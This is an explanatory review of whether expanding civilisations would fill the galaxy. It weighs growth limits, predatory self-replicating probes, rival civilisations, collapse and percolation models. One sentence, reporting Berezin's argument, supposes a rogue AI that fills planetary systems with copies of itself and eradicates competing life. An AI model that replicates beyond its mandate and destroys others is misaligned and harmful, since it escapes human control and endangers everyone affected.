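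Von Hoerner's main conclusion still holds, since no amount of emigration can let a population grow exponentially for long. But people may leave for reasons other than crowding, as he accepted. Wright and colleagues point out that crowding was not the main reason Europeans first settled the Americas or Australia. Small groups went for social and political reasons once they had suitable ships. Such groups do almost nothing to relieve crowding at home, but they can start colonies.

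For the same reason, Wright and colleagues reject the light-speed limit as an explanation for the Fermi paradox. McInnes supposed that a civilisation that reached the limit would either collapse or deliberately stop growing, and that settlement would then end. Wright and colleagues agree that exponential growth soon runs into physical limits, but see no reason why growth could not slow while colonies continued to send out ships.

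### More territory without more energy

Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, treat a civilisation's territory and its energy use as separate quantities, although Kardashev's scale is often taken to mean that the two grow together. They define a luminosity limit for a region of any given size as the most energy that a civilisation could obtain from the starlight there. A civilisation can remain far below this limit, and could never quite reach it because real machines always lose some energy.

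They compared the limit with ten scenarios for humanity a thousand years from now. In one, people use resources from Venus to Neptune but need only about a third more energy than today. In another, their territory extends to the edge of the solar wind, far beyond Neptune, and their energy use has roughly tripled. In two, humanity is confined to Earth and uses less energy than now. Only one scenario exceeds the level of a Type I civilisation. Its energy use is about 17,000 times today's, close to what a thousand years of 1% annual growth would produce.

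Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025) built the ten scenarios in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* by combining possible political, economic, social and technological developments, discarding contradictory combinations, and working out what technology each remaining future would need to meet basic human needs. They argue that extending a growth curve ignores how technology depends on the society that uses it. All ten scenarios assume that humans survive and stay within the solar system, so they offer little evidence about settling other stars. They are also not forecasts: they show that wide expansion without exponential growth in energy use is a coherent possibility, but not how likely it is.

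Starlight may not be the final limit on energy, because the Sun turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light over its lifetime of about 10 billion years. A civilisation that could release more of the energy in matter might exceed the luminosity limit, and Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis discuss hypothetical "stellivores" that would feed on stars directly. Such a civilisation would still be limited by the energy contained in the mass available to it, given by E = mc². Converting the Sun's entire mass into usable energy would sustain the Sun's present output for about 15 trillion years. If energy use started at that level and grew by 1% a year, the same mass would last about 2,600 years.

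Expansion at a steady speed requires much less growth. The occupied volume grows at a yearly rate of g = 3v/R, where v is the speed of the front and R is its distance from home. If the front moves at a tenth of the speed of light, as in Hart's calculation, the volume grows by 0.1% a year at 300 light years from home and by 0.03% at 1,000 light years. New colonies account for all of that increase. Physical limits would therefore end exponential growth of 1% a year within a few thousand years, but they would not stop a front from crossing the galaxy.

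A civilisation expanding beyond the galaxy would eventually meet a limit too, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating and galaxies beyond a certain distance are already out of reach, even at the speed of light. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates that if a civilisation spread at more than about 26% of the speed of light, signals from most of the volume it finally occupied could never reach its home galaxy. The limit on travel lies billions of light years away, so it would not prevent a civilisation from settling the Milky Way.

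## Would predators or rivals hold back expansion in space?

Physical limits would end rapid growth in energy use within a few thousand years, but a front of settlers or probes could keep moving. On Earth, enemies and competitors also hold populations down, and Chyba and Hand suggest that they could do the same to self-replicating probes. Machines that copy themselves with occasional errors can evolve away from the one fixed purpose that people who imagine them filling the galaxy tend to give them, because evolution favours whatever leaves more copies. Some probes might start to prey on others, and a food chain could develop. The probes at the bottom would multiply more slowly and therefore spread more slowly.

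Predators could explain an empty galaxy only if they slowed the expansion front several thousandfold or stopped it altogether. If a probe normally took 100 years to fly five light years and copy itself, predators would have to stretch that step to more than 500,000 years.

### Predators at 500 stars

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, tested the proposal with a computer model. He expected probes to benefit from predation, because dismantling another probe probably takes less energy than building a copy from raw material. He scattered 500 stars through a ring of the galaxy between about 23,000 and 33,000 light years from its centre, and joined them with the shortest set of links that connects them all. At each star, the numbers of probes followed the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey, with a carrying capacity, K, for the prey.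 Both kinds of probe also moved along the links to neighbouring stars, at a lower rate between stars that were farther apart.

The model counts probes in thousands and time in millions of years. In the base case the prey have a growth rate, r, of 0.6 and a carrying capacity of 20. Predators kill prey at a rate, a, of 1.33, produce young at a rate, b, of 1 and die at a rate, q, of 1. If we ignore the small flows between stars, the predators hold steady when

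N* = q/b = 1

which means 1,000 prey at each star. The prey hold steady when

P* = (r/a)(1 − N*/K) = (0.6/1.33) × 0.95 ≈ 0.43

or about 430 predators. Predators therefore reduce the prey to 5% of what each star could support. Across the network there are about 500,000 prey instead of 10 million, yet no star is empty. Forgan put probes at only one star to begin with, and they reached all the others.

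He then cut the flow between stars to a millionth of its original value. The populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but the final totals were very similar. When he let the prey's growth rate, the carrying capacity or the flow differ from star to star, numbers kept rising and falling, but prey still survived throughout the network. He concluded that predation does not solve the Fermi paradox.

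None of these variations changed the predators' own birth and death rates, which determine how many prey are left. If predators turned prey into young a thousand times as efficiently, the formula would give one prey probe per star. At ten thousand times, it would give a tenth of a probe, which is impossible, and the prey at a real star could die out by chance. The predators there would then starve, and prey from another star could settle the system again. Efficient predators might therefore clear the prey from many stars for a time, but clearing every star at once would be much harder.

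The prey's growth rate is also a guess. At 0.6 per million years, their numbers take 1.2 million years to double. The probes in Freitas and Merkle's example multiply 2.7-fold every 500 years, a growth rate more than 3,000 times as high. In Forgan's equations, that rate would still leave 1,000 prey at each star but would support about 1.4 million predators. Chyba and Hand themselves doubted that anyone could choose such numbers with confidence.

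### Predators that can also mine

A fox starves without rabbits because it can't live on grass. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, argue that a predatory probe would be different. They imagine an error that stops a probe from recognising other probes as its own kind, so that it treats them as material. Such a probe would probably still be able to mine asteroids. They therefore add a term for raw material to the predators' equation:

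dP/dt = bNP − qP + gP

where g is the rate at which predators multiply by mining. (Their full version also has a small term for prey that mutate into predators.) If g is greater than q, the predators increase even when no prey are left.

In Chen and colleagues' main example, g is 0.95 and q is 0.2, so predators without prey grow at a rate of 0.75. The prey would grow at a rate of about 1 if left alone, but they decline whenever there are more than about two predators in the model's units. In Forgan's model, predators starve when prey become scarce, which lets the prey recover. Predators that can mine never starve, so they multiply exponentially while the original probes die out. When Chen and colleagues removed the mining term, predators again needed prey to survive, and the populations went through cycles or settled at a steady level.

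Reducing the growth rate from 1 to 0.75 would slow an expanding front by only about 13%, according to Skellam's formula. A predator that fills the galaxy is also expanding, so it makes no difference to the Fermi paradox whether the machines in our asteroid belt are the original design or mutants that consumed the originals. But Chen and colleagues did not model the distances between stars, so the spread through the galaxy is an inference from what happens in one place.

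Some mutants might also lose the ability to mine. Chen and colleagues think this is more likely if designers add safeguards, such as a code that stops a probe from mining once it no longer recognises its own kind. A single error could then produce a predator that lives only on the original probes, and growth would no longer be exponential. They advise anyone who wants probes to spread to keep the mining and recognition functions separate.

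### Could predators catch the front?

Wiley objects more simply to Chyba and Hand's proposal that predators have to catch their prey. Probes at the front travel at full speed and leave each star as soon as they have copied themselves. Predators that arise behind them fly no faster and also have to stop to make copies. If the first predators appear east of the home star, the probes heading west will reach the far side of the galaxy before the predators overtake them. The lungworm of Australia's cane toads lags behind the toads' front for a similar reason.

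Predators that arise at the front could hold back expansion more, by destroying the probes around them and leaving the stars beyond unvisited in what Wiley calls a predator shadow. If this happened on every side, they could enclose the original probes. Only this version of the proposal would support the strong claim, because growth would end with reachable stars still empty. But the predators would have to be unable to mine, or they could settle the empty stars themselves. They would also have to enclose the probes of almost every civilisation that launched any, because several enclosed regions could together cover the galaxy.

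A civilisation might also build hunters on purpose. Kipping recounts that Sagan and Newman suggested this in 1983, and rejects the idea because of Forgan's result. But that result is about mutants that starve without prey. Designed hunters could mine, like the predators in Chen and colleagues' model, and might eliminate their targets. Their makers could also programme them to stay rare, so that a galaxy with a few hunters at every star would look empty. But the hunters would have to reach all those stars first, so the expansion would have succeeded, even if it was hard to see.

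### Would copying errors produce predators at all?

Engineers can already copy data with very few errors, and Tipler pointed out in 1980 that designers could ensure that a faulty probe would not work. Wiley compares the risk from faulty probes with cancer, which also begins with copying errors. Sending one probe to each of the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars takes about 100 billion replications. Cells in a human body divide about 10,000 trillion times in a lifetime, which is 100,000 times as many, and many people never get cancer.

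This comparison is less reassuring if each star has many probes. Filling the galaxy would take 2,000 trillion replications at 20,000 probes per star, the carrying capacity in Forgan's base case. That is a fifth of the cell divisions in a human life, and about four in ten people develop cancer. The body also has an immune system that can reach nearly every cell, whereas a faulty probe may be light years from the nearest healthy one.

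In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, the engineer Alex Ellery proposes error-correcting codes and a cap on the number of generations, like the limit on how often most human cells can divide. But a low cap would defeat the purpose of the probes. If each generation flies five light years, a cap of 50 generations would stop them 250 light years from home, while crossing the galaxy would take about 20,000.

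Errors might also disable the probes before any became predators. Kowald (2016) points out in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that each probe's machines build the machines of the next. Small faults in cutting or welding could therefore accumulate even if the blueprint stayed perfect. Biologists call the resulting breakdown an error catastrophe. Living cells face the same danger because ribosomes, which build proteins, themselves contain proteins.

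In Kowald's example, each generation of probes works 5% less well than the one before, and a probe can no longer copy itself once its performance falls to 10% of the original. After n generations performance is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 0.1 when n is 45. With stars five light years apart, the probes get no farther than 225 light years. They also slow down, taking 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100.

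The distance depends heavily on the assumed loss. If each generation lost 1% instead of 5%, the probes would reach about 1,150 light years. To cross the galaxy, they could lose no more than about 0.01% per generation. But there need not be a steady loss. Kowald explains that errors in living cells level off instead of accumulating, because ribosomes are accurate enough. Probes could achieve the same by measuring new parts against fixed standards. Human machine tools have become far more precise over the past two centuries, even though older tools made the newer ones.

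Kowald accepts that designers could avoid an error catastrophe, but doubts that they would want to. Greater accuracy makes a probe slower to copy, and builders who live for a few thousand years at most gain little from stars that their probes reach long after they have died. This may be true of many builders, but a single civilisation that accepted slower copying could still fill the galaxy. The error argument is also hard to reconcile with the predator argument, because copying has to be poor enough to produce predators repeatedly, yet good enough to keep both predators and prey working for thousands of generations.

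### When two expanding civilisations meet

Established species often keep newcomers rare, but colonists arriving in a lifeless planetary system would face none. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) describes a simulation in which colonists on an empty planet begin to use its resources. If another civilisation already lives there, the two eventually fight, and their technology and strength decide the result. The simulation models these fights with equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War to describe battles.

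In the best-known version of Lanchester's equations, a side's power is each fighter's effectiveness multiplied by the square of the number of fighters. A hundred settlers landing among 10,000 defenders would need weapons 10,000 times as effective to be evenly matched. Starships are likely to carry few passengers, so whoever settles a planet first has a large advantage, at least against attackers who want to take it intact.

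Competition at the front of an expansion need not stop the expansion. *Competition at the front of expanding populations* (2026) describes experiments by Oskar Hallatschek and colleagues, who let different strains of microbe spread together over empty ground. The strains separated into single-strain sectors, even when they grew equally fast. The microbes still filled the ground, though competition determined which strain held each sector.

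Models of civilisations that spread between galaxies treat rivals in much the same way. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) assumes that a civilisation that starts expanding continues until it meets another expanding civilisation or the expansion of the universe puts the remaining galaxies out of reach. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) describes the galaxies behind a rival's border as already full of that rival's technology.

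In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues assume that expanding civilisations stop where they meet, and that each then keeps its territory unless another displaces it. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. These estimates depend on a disputed assumption that advanced life has to pass through several very unlikely stages of evolution. Whatever the true numbers are, rivals in this model limit one another by occupying space, so they leave none of it empty.

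War could change this if each side destroyed whatever it could not hold, but the destruction would have to continue for as long as anyone nearby could resettle the ruins, which might be billions of years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) considers the opposite possibility, in which defence becomes so much easier than attack that a balance of power lasts indefinitely. Both sides would then keep their territory.

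*Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) argues that cooperative civilisations would have an advantage over hostile ones because neighbours could defend one another. Such an alliance might well hold back an aggressor. But it would need several civilisations close together, and the paper predicts that benevolent ones would build a dense network across the galaxy, so the aggressor would be stopped by an alliance that had already expanded itself.

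### The first to expand

Most expanding civilisations may never meet a rival. Suppose 1,000 civilisations arise in the galaxy at random times over five billion years. On average they appear five million years apart, while Hart's settlers would cross the galaxy in about a million years. If the first civilisation expands promptly, it will usually have taken most of the galaxy before the second one arises.

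Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argues that the first life to achieve interstellar travel necessarily eradicates all competition. It might do so unintentionally, as builders harm ants when they demolish an anthill. Even if most members of a civilisation were careful, one rogue AI that filled planetary systems with copies of itself would be enough to wipe out the competition. Any species that sees no other civilisations must therefore have arisen before an expanding civilisation reached it. Berezin concludes that humans are the first to arrive and will probably be the last to leave, although he hopes he is wrong.

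Berezin's explanation is consistent with what astronomers see, but the sky would also look empty if humans were alone in the galaxy or if no civilisation ever expanded. The empty sky therefore does not favour it over these alternatives. Even if humans are first, they may not expand. The word "necessarily" is also too strong, because a civilisation could settle only lifeless systems, although it would have to enforce that rule on all its colonies.

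However, Berezin identifies a serious weakness in the idea that rivals hold back expansion: the first civilisation to expand has no rivals. If it stayed at home, another might later take its place. Forethought estimates that if all life on Earth dies out, there is around a 50% chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of the cosmos. This is a guess, but it shows why removing one expanding civilisation might do little to keep a region empty. In *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions*, Berezin (2019) went on to offer a different explanation, in which competition inside a civilisation eventually makes it collapse.

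## Would every civilisation stop by choice or by collapse?

A civilisation without rivals could still choose to stop expanding, or it could collapse. Several writers suspect that nearly every technological society does one or the other. If so, growth would end with almost all reachable stars still empty, as the strong claim requires.

### The Sustainability Solution

In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) question the assumption that civilisations expand exponentially. The Earth has a fixed mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate, so no society on it can increase its use of resources forever. A fast-growing civilisation must therefore slow down or collapse, and the same may be true on the scale of a galaxy. Slow-growing civilisations could last, and might travel in space, but would not have reached us yet. Another civilisation might have filled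 the galaxy and then collapsed, leaving ruins that nobody has found. On this view, our failure to observe extraterrestrials is evidence against civilisations that sustain fast growth, but not against extraterrestrials in general.

Their evidence comes from human history. The !Kung San of the Kalahari, who are as intelligent as anyone else, did not expand exponentially, and world population growth is slowing. Their main example of collapse is Easter Island, where the population probably did not crash before Europeans arrived.

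A bigger difficulty is that even very slow growth would fill the galaxy. Reaching every star takes 37 doublings, or one every 270 million years over the galaxy's 10 billion years. A civilisation could hold the population of every world constant, add new worlds at that rate, and still fill the galaxy. Slow growth can therefore explain the empty sky only if civilisations almost completely stop founding settlements. Haqq-Misra and Baum also accept that a civilisation could fill the galaxy quickly and then become sustainable. Their only reason for thinking that this hasn't happened is that nobody has observed such a civilisation, which is what they set out to explain.

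Likavčan (2025), in *The Grass of the Universe*, asks what technology would be like in a lasting society. Cyanobacteria poisoned many other microbes with oxygen before life adapted to it, and human industry now has a similar problem with carbon dioxide. Likavčan suggests that technology survives in the long run only if what it takes in and gives off fits the cycles of the living world. Astronomers could not tell such technology from nature at a distance. He presents this as speculation. It would better explain why we can't see distant civilisations than why none of them has settled here.

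### Compact city-states

In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Ćirković (2008) thinks advanced civilisations would prefer efficiency to size. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading to gain resources, with a "city-state", which stays in or near its home system and makes the best use of what it has. He expects computation to be the main activity of such a society, and distance slows computation because signals take longer to travel. A signal crosses the Earth's orbit in 17 minutes, but a message to a star five light years away and its reply would take ten years.

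Ćirković also expects advanced civilisations to consist largely of minds that run on machines. He argues that the desire for many descendants and more living space comes from natural selection, so such minds would have little reason to keep it. They also wouldn't have to leave when their star burned out. Stars turn less than 1% of their mass into usable energy, while the gravity of the dead star could supply at least ten times as much. Expansion would also take a lot of resources, could destroy life on other worlds, and would require forces that a government could turn against its own citizens. City-states would still watch the galaxy out of curiosity, using tiny probes.

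These are good reasons for many civilisations to stay small. The argument about motives is weaker, because minds that can easily copy themselves are also subject to selection, whatever they are made of. If some make more copies than others and the copies share that tendency, the tendency will spread.

Ćirković mentions that city-states might deal with exceptions by containing any neighbour that tried to build an empire. But if 1,000 civilisations were spread evenly across the galaxy's disc, neighbours would be nearly 3,000 light years apart. By the time one of them saw the first colony ship leave, settlers advancing at a tenth of the speed of light could have reached several hundred thousand stars. City-states could react faster if they kept armed probes near every star, but then their own machines would already fill the galaxy.

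### Cities and ever more frequent crises

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, propose a specific mechanism for collapse. They start from research by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wages, patents, crime and disease rise more than proportionally with a city's population. The typical exponent, β, is about 1.2, so a city with twice as many people produces about 2.3 times as much. The usual explanation is that people in larger cities have more contact with one another. Bettencourt's team described the growth of a city with the equation

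dN/dt = (Y/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

where N is the population, Y sets the scale of the resources it produces, R is what it takes to maintain one person and E is what it takes to add one. If β is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as the city grows, and N becomes infinite after a finite time. For example, if we ignore maintenance, a population that starts out growing at 2% a year with β at 1.2 becomes infinite after 250 years.

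Resources would run out before then, so the city must innovate to get onto a new path. The time until the next crisis is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), where N is the population at the start of the new path. If each path starts with ten times as many people as the last and nothing else changes, this time falls from 250 years to 158, 100, 63 and then 40.

Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into one city with the same kind of growth. Crises would then come faster and faster until the civilisation failed to innovate in time, which they call burnout. They calculate that a civilisation could in theory keep innovating in time forever if β is below 2, but this depends on how quickly the population rises between resets. In the example with tenfold increases, all the intervals add up to less than 700 years. If β exceeded 2, perhaps because artificial agents did most of the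 communicating, they think the civilisation's lifetime would have a firm upper limit.

The alternative is a "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation recognises where it is heading and learns to put stability and well-being ahead of growth before it burns out. Wong and Bartlett's examples include the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the 1982 moratorium on whaling, and the reduction of nuclear arsenals from more than 70,000 warheads to fewer than 14,000. They also cite Bhutan, whose government aims to maximise "Gross National Happiness", though they admit it may be a special case. Growth stops either way, so it would not matter how many civilisations awaken and how many burn out.

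Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this, and that city-like societies may be peculiar to Earth. Their examples of awakening show that people can stop a particular kind of damage, but the world economy kept growing throughout. World population also counts against their argument. It followed this kind of accelerating curve for centuries, which is why von Hoerner could use a formula that became infinite in 2026. Growth then slowed because families had fewer children, without a collapse or a collective decision to stop.

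Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that a pattern among cities need not hold for a whole civilisation. It doesn't hold even for all cities, since crime in India rises less than proportionally with population, with an average exponent of 0.87. Wong and Bartlett had pointed to abandoned cities such as Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá. Jackson and Criado-Perez reply that these were local collapses, after which neighbouring societies took over much of the people's knowledge and resources. The eastern Roman Empire, for instance, flourished after the western one fell. Societies also differ, so those that grow later can learn from the crises of earlier ones. Jackson and Criado-Perez are hopeful that future governments will do this well, but their argument requires only that some civilisations manage it.

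### What an explanation has to show

Wright and colleagues argue that anyone who uses unsustainable growth to explain the Fermi paradox must name a mechanism that makes fast-growing civilisations collapse, show why it stops settlement as well as growth, and show why it applies to every species, and to every part of each species, at all times.

Wong and Bartlett come closest to showing that continued growth leads to collapse. Haqq-Misra and Baum name resource depletion, but a shortage can slow growth without causing a collapse. It is harder to show that a civilisation that stops growing would also stop spreading, because a society with a constant population can still send out a ship. Wright and colleagues calculate that one successful ship from each settlement every 10,000 years would be enough to fill the galaxy. Sustainable living would help a civilisation spread, since settlements that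 last longer have more time to found others.

The third demand concerns what Wright and colleagues call the monocultural fallacy, which is to explain the behaviour of all civilisations at all times by a motive that might hold for one. They take the argument from Hart. If the inhabitants of a planet of the star Vega had no interest in space travel in 600,000 BC, that would explain why they didn't visit the Earth then, but their descendants might have felt differently a thousand years later, or a thousand years after that. It also wouldn't explain why the inhabitants of other stars didn't visit.

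Even a small chance that a civilisation will change its mind matters over millions of years. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of founding its first settlement in any given millennium, the chance that it still has none is 37% after a million years and about one in 22,000 after ten million. This assumes that the civilisation survives and that its chance of leaving doesn't fall over time, as it might if the society became less open to change.

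Ćirković may be right that city-states are far more common than empires, but Hart's argument requires only one civilisation to expand. If there have been so few civilisations that none expanded, then technological civilisations are rare, which is close to what Hart concluded.

### Why distant settlements are hard to stop together

People on one planet can share news within a second and can negotiate, vote or force one another to obey, but settlements around different stars can't. Wright and colleagues argue that once messages take a large part of a lifetime to arrive, separate cultures will develop and nobody will be able to hold them to a common policy. They call the result a supercivilisation, meaning many civilisations with a common origin that are too far apart to act as one. They compare this with European empires, whose rulers could control overseas colonies only at great expense, even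 though ships crossed the ocean in weeks or months.

Distance also makes it less likely that all settlements would collapse together. A self-sufficient colony on Mars could survive a war or plague that destroyed life on Earth, and people around another star could survive a disaster that struck the whole solar system. Expansion continues if a settlement usually starts at least one other before it dies. Haqq-Misra and Baum treat a civilisation as a single unit that grows or collapses together, and McInnes likewise assumes a shared economy in the argument about the light-speed limit.

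Wiley estimated how much one settlement could add to another's overcrowding. He took a design for a fusion-powered starship that needs about 20 years to collect its fuel from Jupiter, and assumed it could carry 200 people. Split among four neighbouring systems, that is 50 migrants per system every 20 years, or two or three a year, far too few to overcrowd a settlement of a million people. Bringing raw materials home from another star would make even less sense, because it is easier to move people to resources than resources to people. A collapsing society might also lose the ability to build starships.

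Wiley's figures are illustrative, and he accepts that they may not apply to machine minds. Such minds could perhaps travel as radio signals, and so could a harmful program or ideology. The delay in signals between settlements also matters less to beings that live for 100,000 years and rarely change their views. But for creatures with lifespans like ours, it is hard to see how one crisis could bring down thousands of settlements.

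### Selection among settlements

If some settlements are more willing to expand than others, they will found most of the later ones. This resembles the argument that large families could restore high fertility. Suppose one of 100 settlements founds a new settlement every 10,000 years and the other 99 never do. If every new settlement behaves like its founder, there will be 128 expanding settlements after 70,000 years, outnumbering the 99 that never expand. After 100,000 years, expanding settlements will make up 91% of the total.

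Wiley draws the same lesson from human history, replying to Haqq-Misra and Baum that Western societies, rather than the !Kung San, colonised much of the Earth and did not burn out first. But those societies expanded largely by taking land from its inhabitants. Selection among settlements does not require conquest if there are enough empty planets.

Selection can favour expansion only if settlements vary in their willingness to expand. That seems likely if they are many light years apart and face different conditions. But selection can't begin until somebody has founded a settlement elsewhere.

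New settlements must also tend to inherit the disposition to expand. The people who board a starship are probably keener on founding colonies than those who stay behind, just as the cane toads at the front are those that travelled farthest. But their children did not choose to go and may not share their keenness. The Hawaiians, for example, descended from great voyagers but apparently gave up long voyages. If only half of new settlements share their founder's disposition, the number of expanders in the example still grows by half every 10,000 years. If more than a third of all expanders also lose interest in each period, and none regain it, eventually no expanders will be left.

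Finally, selection for expansion requires empty systems within reach, because an expansionist settlement surrounded by occupied systems founds no more colonies than a contented one. Selection is therefore strongest at the front of the expansion, where most of the empty systems are and where it matters most for filling the galaxy.

The same process can favour moderate growth. Settlements that grow too fast and ruin their planet before launching a ship leave no successors, while a stable settlement that occasionally sends out a ship may leave many. Even if Haqq-Misra and Baum are right that fast growers disappear, the descendants of slow growers could still fill the galaxy.

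### Could every civilisation still stop?

One reply is that all technological societies, whether or not they share a culture, may face a common danger before they can leave their home planet. Climate change is a candidate, because any civilisation that burns fuel adds carbon dioxide to its air. Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, modelled a population whose growth rate rises as it burns more fuel and falls as the planet warms, and fitted the model to the Earth since 1820. In the fitted model, a warming of 5 °C causes enough extra deaths to cancel the population's original growth rate, and 10 °C has four times the effect.

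Savitch's team then varied the planet's distance from its star and the amount of carbon dioxide in its starting atmosphere. In a large share of cases, warming ended growth well before the population reached the planet's carrying capacity. But they assumed that all energy comes from burning fuel, that nothing removes the carbon dioxide, and that the civilisation does not respond to the warming. The danger could therefore be common, but the model does not show that it is inescapable. A population that stops growing may also still be able to build starships.

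How reliably a common danger must stop civilisations depends on how many face it. If 10,000 have arisen in the galaxy, each must have had only about a one-in-14,000 chance of surviving for there to be an even chance that none did. If only ten have arisen, each could have had about a one-in-15 chance. A common danger is therefore a much more believable explanation if civilisations are already rare.

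Another reply is that a civilisation could settle a few systems and program the machines that run each settlement with a rule against expanding farther. This avoids the problem of light delay, because settlements that follow the same rule don't need to consult one another. If engineers can copy a probe's blueprint almost without error, they could copy the rule just as accurately.

However, the rule would have to last for a very long time. If a hundred settlements survived for a billion years, each one's chance of breaking the rule in a given millennium would have to be less than one in 100 million to keep the expected number of breaches below one. Neighbours could try to stop a settlement that broke the rule, but if they failed, selection would favour its descendants. Even if the copies were perfect, the inhabitants might reinterpret the rule or replace the machines. Accurate copying would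 also preserve the instructions of a civilisation that told its machines to expand.

The best reply is that civilisations stop before the first ship leaves. While a civilisation occupies a single planet, one policy or one collapse can affect all of it, and there are no separate settlements for selection to act on. Starships may also be so expensive that only a whole society could build one, which would let the majority prevent a minority from leaving. Ćirković notes that a worldwide totalitarian government might last a long time. He adds that if totalitarianism is more likely than people usually assume, it may partly explain why nobody has detected other civilisations.

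Wiley accepts early collapse as a possible explanation, but only if it happened on almost every planet with a technological civilisation. It would also have to happen soon, because he expects self-replicating probes to become possible within 200 to 500 years of a civilisation's technological rise. That estimate is a guess, and starships may take much longer.

A peaceful decision to stay at home could be reversed. Ćirković's city-states and Wong and Bartlett's awakened civilisations are supposed to be long-lived, which gives some group in each of them more time to change its mind. Collapse might not be permanent either. Wong and Bartlett think that, given enough time, survivors might rebuild cities or another species on the same planet might build its own. Any new civilisation would have its own chance to launch a ship.

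## Could settlement stall on its own, and what does the empty sky show?

A civilisation that launches a first ship may still not fill the galaxy. Even if nobody decides to stop and no disaster strikes all the settlements, settlers may multiply so slowly, or found so few new settlements, that expansion is very slow or stops. Several researchers have modelled when this would happen.

### Slow growth at the frontier

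Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, objected that Hart had confused the speed of a ship with the speed of a front. A new colony has to grow for a long time before it can send out ships of its own. They treated settlement as diffusion, much as Skellam had treated muskrats, except that people emigrate more readily as their world fills up. Apart from a factor close to one, their front moves at

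v = d√(rψ/6)

where r is the growth rate on an uncrowded world, ψ the share of the population that emigrates each year and d the distance between habitable systems. The speed of the ships does not appear.

Newman and Sagan assumed a population growth rate, r, of 0.0001 per year, doubling the population about every 7,000 years. They also assumed that one person in 100 million emigrates each year and that habitable systems are about ten light years apart. The front then advances about four light years per million years, more slowly than the Voyager spacecraft. It would take over 30 million years to reach us from the nearest civilisation, and they doubted that anyone would keep colonising for that long. Crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light years at that speed would take more than 20 billion years, longer than the universe has existed.

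With no population growth, the time for the nearest front to reach us rises to 13 billion years. Wright and colleagues give roughly this figure as the time a civilisation with zero growth would need to colonise the whole galaxy. The figure assumes that the total population never rises, so colonists can't multiply even on an empty planet. That is an odd assumption, because a civilisation could keep its numbers steady at home and still let 10,000 settlers on a new world grow to a billion.

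The slow-growth result depends heavily on the rates. Newman and Sagan estimated that three in 10,000 Europeans moved to North America each year in the eighteenth century. With that emigration rate and an r of 1% a year, the same formula gives a front that crosses the galaxy in about 14 million years. They thought such rates far too high for starships, and they may be right. But the model also assumes that emigration depends on crowding, while a few hundred people might leave for some other reason.

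### Colonies that stay at home

Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, modelled another way settlement could fail. In the model, ships have a maximum range, so each colony can reach only a few neighbouring systems. A colony settles those neighbours with probability P; otherwise, it never sends a ship. Physicists call this kind of process percolation because they first studied it in liquids seeping through porous material.

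Suppose each system has six neighbours, as on a cubic grid. If P is below about 0.31, the expansion always stops after a finite number of settlements. This threshold is higher than one fifth because branches of the expansion keep running into one another. If they never met, the threshold would be one fifth, since each new colony has five neighbours besides the one that founded it. Above 0.31 the expansion can continue indefinitely, but it leaves empty regions enclosed by colonies that send no ships. Landis suggested that the Earth might lie in such a region.

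Large empty regions occur only when P is close to the threshold. The chance that all six neighbours of a system are stay-at-homes is (1 − P)⁶, which is 9% when P is 1/3, 1.6% when P is 1/2 and one in a million when P is 0.9. Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) describes a later model by Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman in which most of the large voids filled in and the largest remaining one was only about 30 light years across.

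*Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model*, a student research project, simulates a civilisation in which each planet can found only a limited number of colonies. An epidemic keeps growing if each patient infects more than one other person, but on the students' flat map of 200 habitable planets, a civilisation could fill the galaxy only if each planet founded more than three colonies. This is presumably because neighbours often aimed for the same few targets. Even then, settlements on poor planets died out and left gaps that the surrounding planets could not refill, because they had used up their expeditions.

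That decline follows from giving every planet a fixed lifetime quota. If a planet could send one more ship whenever a neighbouring settlement failed, the gap would close again.

### Stars that move

In both Landis's grid and the students' map, the stars do not move. Real stars near the Sun drift past one another at about 30 kilometres per second, or 100 light years in a million years. A colony surrounded by colonies that don't send out settlers therefore gains new neighbours, and the border of an empty region breaks up.

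Wright and colleagues based their estimate on this motion. They assumed that ships travel no faster than the stars drift and no farther than about 33 light years, and that each colony launches one every 10,000 years. New stars come within range roughly every 100,000 years. The settled systems spread through the galaxy like one gas mixing into another, and the galaxy's rotation helps by pulling neighbouring stars apart. In their model, the galaxy fills within 100 million to a billion years, even if the ships never improve.

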